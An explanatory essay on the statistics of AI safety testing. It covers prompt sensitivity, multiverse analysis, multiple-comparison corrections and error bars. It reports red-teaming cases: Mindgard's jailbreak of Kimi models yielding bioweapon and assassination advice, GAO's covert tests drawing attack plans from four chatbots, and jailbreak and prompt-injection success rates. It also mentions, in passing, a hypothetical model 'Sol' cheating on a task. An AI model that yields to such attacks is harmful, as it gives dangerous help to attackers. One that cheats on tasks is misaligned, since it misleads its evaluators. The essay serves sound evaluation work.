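The wording of a prompt can greatly change the results on one task while barely changing the average. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 198 difficult science questions, 100 times each with every version of the prompt. Asking politely improved the results on some questions and worsened them on others, and these differences largely cancelled out over the whole set. They cannot cancel out this way when a tester studies only one dangerous task. Fangcun's shutdown tests on the DeepSeek model showed a much larger effect, but the instructions in those tests differed in meaning as well as wording.

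Results also vary when the tester changes nothing. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. Most papers run each task once and report the share solved. In this study, that share varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The variation persisted at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove it.

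A model whose average score is two points below a limit could cross it in one run of the whole benchmark and not in the next. Results vary even more in small tests. If a tester runs a single task 20 times and the true rate is 10%, the measured rate is typically off by six or seven points in either direction.

### Multiverse analysis

Once the choices are on record, a tester can report the results for every reasonable combination instead of having to defend one. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed this in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. The researcher lists the defensible options at each decision, repeats the analysis for every combination that makes sense, and shows all the results.

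Steegen and colleagues reanalysed one of the two menstrual-cycle studies that Gelman and Loken had criticised. They found five reasonable ways to define the fertile days, and several ways to estimate the cycle, classify the women's relationships and decide whom to exclude. After removing contradictory combinations, they had 120 versions of the data from the study's first experiment and 210 from its second. Some of the published effects were significant under certain combinations and far from significant under others.

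A specification curve, introduced in *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), shows the results of the same kind of exercise in a chart. It orders the estimates from lowest to highest and marks underneath which choices produced each one, so a reader can see whether the high results all depend on the same decision. The paper also provides a test of the whole curve. The researcher repeatedly scrambles the data so that no real effect remains, reruns all the analyses each time, and checks how often chance produces a curve as strong as the original. One of the paper's examples is a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Of 1,728 versions of the analysis, only a small minority gave a significant result.

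Suppose the logs in the invented dispute contain three complications. A strict scorer would reject 12 of the 60 successes as incomplete. Twenty of the failures were tool crashes. The tester also tried five more variants of the task, with no successes in 50 total runs, but dropped them as unsuitable. Each complication can be handled in two ways, so there are eight ways to calculate the winning prompt's success rate.

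| Scoring and variants | Crashes count as failures | Crashes left out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient scoring, 20 variants | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Strict scoring, 20 variants | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Lenient scoring, 25 variants | 24.0% | 26.1% |
| Strict scoring, 25 variants | 19.2% | 20.9% |

Seven of the eight figures exceed the 20% limit, but this proportion is not the probability of a breach. All eight figures come from the same runs, so adding another slightly different scoring rule would change the proportion without adding evidence. The table helps identify the decision that matters, which is the tester's choice to drop five variants. Arguing about crashes or scoring alone would not help the developer, who needs to show that the tester should have kept those variants.

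If a tester left those variants off the list, only the first two rows would remain. All four figures would lie between 24% and 33%, and the results would look consistent. A multiverse analysis shows only the effects of the choices on its list, so a selective list can mislead as badly as a selective result, and may be more persuasive because it looks thorough. The investigator therefore has to build the list from the logs instead of taking it from the tester.

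A reconstruction can also include too much. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) warn against treating options as interchangeable when some are worse or answer a different question. Counting Sol's cheating as success measures something different from counting it as failure, so an average of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours would be meaningless. Averaging over the 50 prompts in the dispute would be just as pointless, so the analysis should keep the winning prompt fixed and vary the scoring and exclusions.

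Trying a new scoring rule or exclusion on saved outputs takes little work, but a new prompt, temperature or scaffold requires new runs. Testing each of the 36 pairings of prompt and scaffold in the earlier example 20 times would take 720 runs, which few testers could afford if each run is a long software task.

### The findings on Kimi

Some testers publish too little about their search for outsiders to reconstruct it. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard got two Moonshot AI models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It published a blog post on 12 September. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on BBC reporting, names Mindgard's founder as Peter Garraghan. Fox News' *Moonshot AI probes Kimi model after bioweapon instruction findings* calls the researcher Peter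 Garrigan, apparently the same man.

Mindgard disclosed which models it tested, when it tested them, and what kinds of advice they gave. Garraghan said the company had withheld the essential details of its method, according to Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents readers from checking how the company obtained the answers. The researchers also did not establish whether the advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

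The findings therefore support the claim that at least one approach got past the safeguards. A fluent answer full of mistakes would also breach Moonshot's safeguards, so the findings do not show that either model can give someone real help in making a biological weapon, which a capability threshold would normally require.

Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests, and it began an internal review. According to Mindgard, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC approached it in September, though Mindgard had sent its first warning on 27 July. The refusal rate does not contradict the finding, because a model could refuse 99 of 100 requests and still answer one, and the internal tests may not have included anything like Mindgard's method. Mediafax reported that Moonshot has not publicly confirmed the findings in full.

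The findings also don't show that Kimi is worse than its rivals. Mediafax reports that the researcher told Fox News that American models have similar problems and that the flaw is fundamental to the technology. Anyone who wants to use the findings against Moonshot in particular would need to know which other models Mindgard tested and how hard it tried with each.

### The covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

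In November 2026, news outlets reported that covert tests had drawn viable plans for attacks from Claude, ChatGPT and two other chatbots. The source was *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress. In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The tests first triggered safeguards on all four, such as refusals or account suspensions, but in less than 12 hours each chatbot supplied information that could help with an attack.

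GAO disclosed more about its search than Mindgard did. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four platforms from survey and web-traffic data and assigned them at random to two scenarios, one involving an explosive and one the electrical grid. GAO reported on all four. These decisions make it harder to suspect that GAO tested many chatbots and published the worst, or gave each one the scenario most likely to produce a bad result. The 12 hours also roughly limit the time spent on each platform.

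GAO withheld the prompts and techniques and did not say which platform produced which plan, so a developer cannot match the report's detailed findings to its own product. According to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, but it did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. In its letter, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*).

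The number of prompts is known for one company, whose representatives discussed more than 300 of them with GAO's Kevin Walsh. They said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals, and others to safer suggestions. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Walsh replies that GAO still got the information it was after. Both can be right, since safeguards that often work can still fail against a persistent user. If the worry is a persistent attacker, Walsh's answer matters more than how often the safeguards worked.

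OpenAI's own review suggests how far apart the two measures can be. The company judged that three responses fell short of its policies, FedScoop reports. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) puts the number of responses reviewed at 325. If the three are among them, the failure rate was about 0.9% by OpenAI's count. OpenAI also sent the underlying requests to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts behind those three responses. GAO did not verify that check, and because it tested a different model, even a perfect result would not show that the original finding was wrong.

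It is harder to say how much of each plan came from the AI. The investigators combined the chatbots' responses with outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate these contributions. GAO then checked the assembled plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and found them largely viable despite errors such as misplaced roads. Because GAO checked the plans as a whole, a reader would need a record of where each part came from to credit their viability to a chatbot.

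Anthropic also objected that GAO had not measured what the same people could have achieved without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results could not support comparisons between platforms. The report is therefore good evidence that people could get past the safeguards of four popular products in spring 2026, but it cannot show that any of the models crossed a threshold defined by how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities or how often it gives dangerous help.

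Repeating the tests would be difficult even with the prompts, because all four companies say they have changed their products since. Two of them also removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. An outside tester therefore needs to save a copy of every exchange as it happens rather than rely on the provider to keep the record.

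## Correcting for the number of prompts tried

Repeating a prompt until it works changes the quantity measured from the one-shot rate to the any-of-*K* rate. Reporting the number of attempts addresses this. Picking the best of many prompts doesn't change the quantity measured, but it usually makes the estimate too high, so the claim needs stronger evidence or a new test of the chosen prompt.

### Repeating a prompt

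For independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the any-of-*K* rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an output that appears in 1% of attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 90 attempts is about 60%, even though the model has not become easier to attack.

Current models have per-attempt rates in this range. The security company Gray Swan tests models with private benchmarks and public contests, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table applies the formula to four of the tracker's per-attempt figures from November 2026.

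| Model and test | One attempt | Any of 10 | Any of 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, public contest | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical misuse | 1.4% | 13% | 72% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical misuse | 5.7% | 44% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, public contest | 11.4% | 70% | over 99% |

Only the one-attempt column contains measurements. The two tests may count attempts differently, because an attempt in the contest is a single message, while the chemical benchmark includes attacks that run over several messages. On the chemical benchmark, Neon's rate is four times Astra's for one attempt but less than one and a half times Astra's for 90. Only Neon would exceed a 5% limit on the one-attempt rate, but both models would probably exceed a 50% limit on the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds.

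The tracker also contains any-of-*K* rates. It tests prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nemotron. If the attacks were independent and equally strong, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Astra's 2.9% score for biological misuse is the rate for a single attempt, so it is not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3%.

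A tester who has run a prompt *n* times, with *c* successes, can estimate the any-of-*K* rate from those runs. Putting the measured rate *c*/*n* into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use an unbiased estimator instead:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *K*) / C(*n*, *K*)

C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* runs out of *n*, so the estimator is the share of those choices that include at least one success. Suppose a prompt succeeds once in 20 runs. Half of the possible sets of ten runs include that success, so the estimator gives an any-of-10 rate of 50%, while the formula with *p* = 5% gives 40%. The estimator can be far off in any one test, but its errors cancel out over many tests. If the prompt's true success rate were 5%, its true any-of-10 rate would be 40%. Over many tests of 20 runs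 each, the estimator would average 40% and the formula 34%.

The estimator works only when *n* is at least *K*, so 20 runs are too few to estimate an any-of-90 rate. With several tasks, the tester should calculate the rate for each task and then average the results.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Nguyen's team tested DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps a harmful request in layers of fiction, on the small model Vicuna. It worked on 32% of 50 requests with one attempt each. If every request had a 32% chance per attempt, five attempts would succeed on 85% of them, but the measured figure was 66%. This calculation always overestimates success when requests differ in difficulty, because extra attempts are wasted on the easy ones and do little for the hardest. With only 50 requests, chance could also explain part of the gap.

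The same experiment reversed a ranking. Another method, which repeatedly rewrites the request, had scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, but scored 16% when limited to one such search. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this limit reduced the number of starting points as well as the number of attempts, so the number of attempts cannot explain the whole drop.

Attackers differ too. Gray Swan's contest figures cover 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, an average of over 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If everyone had made that many attempts with the same chance of success each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 did. Some people probably made just a few attempts, and a skilled minority probably found methods they could reuse.

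An attack that works once often works again, even on another model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15–50% of attacks in Gray Swan's contests transferred between models. A tester who finds a working attack and varies it will therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts from the early attempts.

The number of attempts is also hard to interpret without a description of how the tester chose them. The nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), 63 of the random attacks (6.3%) and 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%) succeeded on Grok 4.5.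 All 1,500 attacks failed on both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those failures are good evidence about these kinds of attacks, but much weaker evidence about methods the team did not try.

Repeated attempts also create more chances for scoring mistakes. When Nguyen's team sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests once, with no jailbreak, their language-model scorer counted no successes. After 100 attempts per request, the same scorer counted at least one success for half of the requests. The figure was 100% with a cruder scorer, which accepted any answer without a stock refusal phrase, and about 42% when a team member read the answers informally. Some answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

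### Forecasting a large search from a small one

Most testers can afford far fewer attempts than the public will make. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, studied how well a small set of queries predicts the results of a much larger one. They give each query its own success rate, the elicitation probability. The chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds, with one attempt each, is then

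1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The few queries with the highest rates contribute most of this risk, so the method forecasts how the highest rate grows with the number of queries. The logarithm of that rate shrinks towards zero by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast extrapolates this pattern. Suppose the best of 100 queries works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The natural logarithm of the rate has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it shrinks by a third twice more, the best of 10,000 queries will work 4.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 will work 13% of the time.

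To test the method, Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude trained without refusals to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a line to the ten highest rates in a small sample and compared its forecast with the larger set. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true highest rate in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries, rather than only the top ten, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases.

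Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for keywords. In that experiment, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

If a forecast of 5% could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%, which is too wide a range to show whether it exceeds a 20% limit. Such forecasts can help a developer decide how many more tests to run or which safeguards to prepare, but they are poor grounds for an accusation. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones, which isn't true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

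They read most of the probabilities directly from the model, which avoided a further problem. A tester who can see only the outputs has to estimate each prompt's rate from a few runs, so many of the prompts that seem to have the highest rates will have scored high by chance.

### The best of fifty prompts

The tester in the invented dispute ran each of 50 prompts 20 times, and the best prompt succeeded in 8 runs, or 40%. If its true success rate were exactly the 20% limit, it would succeed in 8 or more runs only 3.2% of the time. If it were the only prompt tried, this p-value of 0.032 would count as significant.

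But the tester reported this prompt because it did best. If all 50 prompts sat exactly at the limit, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 8 is

1 − (1 − 0.032)^50 ≈ 0.80

The best of 50 such prompts, all equally effective and compliant with the rule, would score 8.3 out of 20 on average, or about 42%. The tester's 40% is slightly below that average.

The tester could reply that most of the 50 prompts were probably well below the limit. If they all had true rates of 10%, the best would reach 8 successes only about 2% of the time, so this result would suggest that the winning prompt really was different. The other 49 scores help to check this, because a total of around 200 successes in the 1,000 runs would be consistent with a chance result among prompts at the limit, while a total nearer 100 would suggest that the winner had a higher true rate than the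 rest. A correction that protects the developer in every case has to assume that all 50 prompts sit at the limit.

### Rules that any one test can break

A correction is needed because the rule in the dispute refers to "some prompt", which gives the tester 50 chances to win. Drug companies face the same problem when they measure several outcomes, or endpoints, in one trial. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, explains how to handle it in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022).

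A burn treatment might close wounds faster or reduce scarring. If either benefit would be enough for approval, the company has two chances of a false success and must correct for them. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The company then needs no correction, because an ineffective drug would pass only if chance produced a positive result on every symptom it fails to relieve.

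Requiring success on every test makes it easier to miss a real effect. If each of two independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, the chance that both detect it is 64%. The FDA does not let companies compensate by relaxing the standard for each test, and recommends larger trials instead.

AI testers sometimes require success in every trial and sometimes in only one. One of Gray Swan's contests used both rules. An attack counted only if it succeeded in all of several test cases. Extra test cases made a lucky win less likely, so they needed no correction. But competitors could submit many attacks and win with one, so anyone judging a single winning attack would need to correct for the number submitted.

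A developer who wants to prove that all 50 prompts are within the limit must succeed on all 50 tests. The claim therefore needs no correction for the number of prompts, but it is very hard to prove. Even if every prompt were within the limit and each test independently had an 80% chance of confirming it, the chance of confirming all 50 would be about 1 in 70,000.

The FDA exempts exploratory endpoints from correction because companies do not generally use them to support conclusions. For the same reason, a tester who uses the 50-prompt search only to choose a prompt for a new test does not need to correct for that search.

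### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 50 prompts and a 5% risk, a result on any one prompt must have a p-value below 0.001. If the limit is a 20% success rate, 10 successes in 20 runs give a p-value of 0.0026 and 11 give 0.0006, so the tester would need at least 11 successes, well above eight.

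This correction controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. It works regardless of how the tests are related, but it makes a real threshold crossing easier to miss.

Holm's procedure gives the same protection and rejects more null hypotheses. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. If that one passes, it compares the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on until one fails.

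Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Their method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results declared significant. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values is at most 0.05 × *k*/*m*, then declares that result and all results with smaller p-values significant. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation.

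Suppose five prompts give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3.

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.004 | 0.01 (passes) | 0.01 (passes) | 0.01 (passes) |
| 0.011 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.0125 (passes) | 0.02 (passes) |
| 0.02 | 0.01 (fails) | 0.0167 (fails) | 0.03 (passes) |
| 0.04 | 0.01 (fails) | not tested | 0.04 (passes) |
| 0.3 | 0.01 (fails) | not tested | 0.05 (fails) |
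| **Declared significant** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

Holm's method helps only a tester who wants to show that several prompts exceed the limit. It would not help the tester in the dispute, because the best prompt would still have to pass the first step, which is the same as Bonferroni's.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a developer who wants a list of prompts to investigate and can tolerate a few false positives on it. An accusation needs a stricter correction, because under the dispute's rule a single false positive puts an innocent developer in breach. The method also makes it easier for a weak result to pass when it is tested alongside strong ones. The p-value of 0.04 passes only because the table includes three smaller ones, and it would fail if it were tested with only the 0.3. A tester could therefore get a doubtful prompt to pass by adding several that are already known to succeed.

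All three methods require the tester to decide on the list of tests beforehand. According to Gray Swan (2025), its spring 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours, which makes 968 pairings. Anyone who picks out the worst pairing should correct for 968 tests, even if the resulting article mentions only a few of them.

### Prompts that succeed together

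Many prompts in a search are rewordings of one another. If the 50 prompts in the dispute were ten ideas in five wordings each, and all five wordings of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the best prompt would reach 8 successes by luck 28% of the time instead of 80%. In that case, 10 successes would be enough for significance. The tester's result would still not be significant, because its p-value would be 0.063 even if the search had covered only two unrelated prompts.

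Real rewordings lie somewhere between identical and unrelated, and a permutation test can measure the overlap from the data. It needs something to compare with, such as a control model, one whose position relative to the limit is already known. Suppose testers run the same 50 prompts on the suspect model and on a control model that sits exactly at the limit, using the same task variants for both. They then proceed as follows:

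1. For each prompt, subtract the control model's successes from the suspect model's, and note the largest of the 50 differences.
2. For each task variant, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two models' complete sets of results for that variant.
3. Recalculate the 50 differences and note the largest.
4. Repeat the coin tosses and the recalculation thousands of times.
5. Take as the p-value the share of repetitions, counting the original data as one of them, whose largest difference is at least as big as the original.

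Each swap moves all 50 results for a variant at once, so prompts that succeed together still do so after the swap. Near-duplicate prompts therefore add little to the largest difference, and trying them makes the correction only slightly stricter.

The test assumes that if the suspect model were no more dangerous than the control, their results on each variant would be interchangeable. This assumption would fail if the two models had equal overall rates but did better on different variants. The FDA describes such methods as more powerful for correlated endpoints, but warns that their assumptions are hard to check and that they usually need large samples. Without a control model, the testers would have no results to swap and would have to simulate the correlations instead.

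### Comparisons that nobody listed

Some searches have no natural list of tests. Particle physicists look for new particles by scanning a range of masses for a bump in the data, and a large enough range will usually contain one by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. They report both a local p-value, for a bump at least that strong at that particular mass, and a global p-value, for one anywhere in the range.

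In 2015 the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory, recorded more pairs of photons than expected at a mass of about 750 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle mass). Chance alone would produce such an excess about once in 20,000 tries at a given mass, but about once in 50 tries somewhere in the range of masses searched. A second experiment, CMS, had a weaker excess near the same mass, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. By August 2016 both experiments had collected several times as much data, and the excess had disappeared.

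Physicists can calculate the global p-value because the mass range they search has limits, and the detector's precision determines how similar the results at neighbouring masses will be. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) shows how to estimate it from a small number of simulations, by counting how often random noise crosses a low threshold and extrapolating to a high one. The space of possible prompts has no such limits, and there is no agreed measure of how similar two prompts are. A tester can still report both the local and global p-values, but has to get the number of comparisons from the logs.

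Forensic examiners make comparisons that they may not notice. In 2004 the FBI ran a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings through a database covering tens of millions of people, which returned 20 candidates. Examiners matched the print to one of them, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI held him for about two weeks, until the Spanish police identified another man. A print that resembles a suspect's is strong evidence if the police already had a reason to suspect that person, but much weaker if a computer found the resemblance by picking out the closest matches among millions.

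VanderPlas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024) describe a less obvious case in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*. An examiner who wants to know whether a tool cut a wire slides the marks on the wire along the marks the blade makes, looking for the best fit. Each position is a separate chance of a false match, even though the search feels like a single comparison. Suppose the wire is 2 mm wide, the blade is 15 mm long, and the tool has four cutting surfaces. That gives at least 28 non-overlapping positions. If each had a 1% chance of a false match, the examiner would find at least one false match about 25% of the time.

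A scorer who reads a long transcript for any sign of a forbidden action also makes many comparisons, one for each step, though a tester who counted only runs would record one. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a forbidden action, a run with no forbidden actions has an 18% chance of being marked as dangerous.

### When the search adapts to its results

Testers usually try one prompt, read the answers, and revise it instead of writing all their prompts in advance, so correcting for a fixed number of prompts is unreliable.

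The number of tests may itself depend on the results. Suppose a tester tries prompts one at a time, applies Bonferroni using the number tried so far, and stops at the first significant result. The p-value cutoff is 0.05 for the first prompt, 0.025 for the second, and 0.0167 for the third. Although the count seems honest, the chance of a false alarm is about 20% if the system's true performance is exactly at the threshold on every prompt and the tester is willing to try up to 50. Dividing by 50 from the start would have kept that chance below 5%. A tester who doesn't know how long the search will last can use cutoffs that add up to no more than 5% however many prompts are tried, such as 2.5% for the first prompt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous cutoff for each one after that.

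Reusing the same tasks causes another problem. Suppose that in each of ten rounds the tester tries three edits of a prompt on the same 20 tasks and keeps the best. The log shows 30 prompts, but the search could have ended at any of 3^10, or 59,049, final prompts, because different results would have led to different edits. The final prompt may have scored well because of peculiarities of those 20 tasks. A Bonferroni correction would have to cover every prompt the search could have reached, and with one run per task the tester would need 15 successes out of 20. Even that number is right only if the tester would have chosen from the same three edits each time, which nobody can check afterwards.

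Jones and colleagues also warn that optimising a prompt can turn up behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice". A better p-value doesn't solve this problem, because whether such behaviour counts as crossing the threshold depends on which prompts the rule covers.

### Testing the winner on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to stop the search, freeze the prompt, scaffold and scoring rule, and test that prompt on new tasks with new seeds. Even a long or chaotic search cannot have adapted to data that did not exist yet. This is a single test, so it needs no correction.

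Retesting the winning prompt is also more likely to detect a real breach than applying a Bonferroni correction to the original runs. If the prompt's true success rate is 40%, it has a 58% chance of reaching the ordinary standard of 8 successes in 20 new runs, but a 13% chance of reaching the Bonferroni standard of 11 in the original 20.

The tester in the dispute did this and got 60 successes in 200 new runs, or 30%. The developer cannot use the 50 earlier prompts to dispute this figure, although ten runs on each variant may carry less information than ten independent runs. The developer has better reason to question the 500 unexplained runs in the server logs. If they include a failed attempt to confirm another prompt, the tester has run two confirming tests, and Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.025 for each. If the tester had already tried the winning prompt on the same 20 variants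 and revised it after reading the answers, the variants were no longer fresh, and the 30% could be too high for the same reason as the 40%.

Fresh tasks can be expensive, and they are no longer fresh once a tester has looked at the results and changed the prompt. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to use one hidden set for longer. Each time an analyst submits a result from the visible data, a program compares it with the same calculation on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the visible figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If they disagree, it returns the hidden figure with some random noise added. After a fixed number of disagreements, the hidden set can no longer be used.

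In one of their experiments, the labels that the analyst tried to predict were random, so no method could do better than 50%. An analyst who kept consulting an ordinary hidden set to choose variables scored above 60% on it. When the program controlled the analyst's access to the hidden set, the false improvement disappeared. That hidden set had thousands of examples. With only 20 task variants, the noise needed for protection would obscure the result, so the method suits large automated benchmarks much better than a small set of long tasks.

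Other tests allow the tester to look at the results after every run and stop at any time. One way to build such a test is to treat it as a series of bets against the developer's claim that the rate is at most 20%. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. A tester who bets on a true rate of 40% doubles the money after each success (0.4/0.2) and keeps three quarters of it after each failure (0.6/0.8). If the true rate is 20%, the average result of each bet is

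0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

so the tester gains nothing on average, and if the rate is lower, the tester loses. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the money in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. A tester who declares a breach only on reaching 20 therefore raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however often they look.

The winning prompt's original 8 successes in 20 runs would leave the tester with 8.1 units, which is too few even without correcting for the other 49 prompts. The 60 successes in 200 new runs would leave a tester who had bet on 40% with only 3.7 units, because 40% is too far above the observed rate of 30%. A tester who had bet on 30% would have about 280. These figures assume independent runs. Choosing the bet after seeing the data would be another forking path, so the tester has to fix the bet, or a rule for adjusting it,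 in advance.

The tester can also bet the same pot of money while choosing each prompt in light of earlier results. If no prompt that an ordinary user could write exceeds 20%, every bet on a new run is fair or unfavourable, whichever prompt the tester chooses. The tester can therefore switch prompts freely, as long as every run uses fresh tasks and seeds and the pot never restarts from 1. Reaching 20 units would be evidence that at least one of the prompts exceeds the limit, which is all the dispute's rule requires, though it would not identify which one. A long search through poor prompts shrinks the pot, because each failed run loses a quarter of what is left.

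## Putting error bars on the confirming run

In the invented dispute, the tester's confirming run had 60 successes in 200 attempts, or 30%, against a limit of 20%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the figure typically varies between repetitions, which helps show whether 30% is far enough above 20% to support an accusation.

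### The ordinary standard error

Score each run 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *p* be the true success rate. A success lies 1 − *p* above the average and a failure lies *p* below it, so the average squared distance from the average, called the variance, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total of *n* runs has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). The success rate is this total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

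SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Nobody knows the true rate, so the tester puts in the measured 0.30 and gets √(0.3 × 0.7/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

About 95% of the time, a measured rate is no more than 1.645 standard errors above the true one. Subtracting that amount from 30% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 24.7%. A two-sided interval uses 1.96 standard errors in each direction, but a claim that the model crossed the limit depends only on the low end. The lower bound has to be above the limit because, if only the measured rate had to be, a model exactly at the limit would fail about half of all tests.

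By this calculation, the tester's claim holds by a comfortable margin. But the calculation assumes 200 independent runs, whereas the tester ran ten seeds on each of 20 task variants.

### Runs that share a task

If a variant is easy, most of its ten runs will succeed, so the tenth adds little information to the first nine. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method borrowed from the social sciences.

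The variance of a total includes a term for every pair of runs, which measures whether the two tend to fall on the same side of the average. These terms average zero for independent runs, so the ordinary formula leaves them out. Miller assumes that separate clusters (here, the variants) are independent of each other, and puts back the pairs within each cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

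In this formula, *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different runs of the same variant, and *s̄* is the overall success rate. The sum covers every such pair in both orders. When *s̄* is 0.3, two successes contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, two failures contribute 0.09, and a success paired with a failure contributes −0.21.

Suppose six variants succeed in all ten runs and the other fourteen never succeed. Each variant has 90 ordered pairs, so the sum is 6 × 90 × 0.49 + 14 × 90 × 0.09 = 378. Dividing this by 200² and adding the ordinary variance of 0.00105 gives a variance of 0.0105, or a standard error of 10.2 points. Twenty independent runs would give the same standard error, because repeating a run whose result never changes adds no information.

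The formula becomes simpler when every variant has the same number of runs, *m*. Let *r* be the correlation between two runs of the same variant, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The average product is then *r* × *s̄*(1 − *s̄*), and there are *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so

SE²(clustered) = SE² × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

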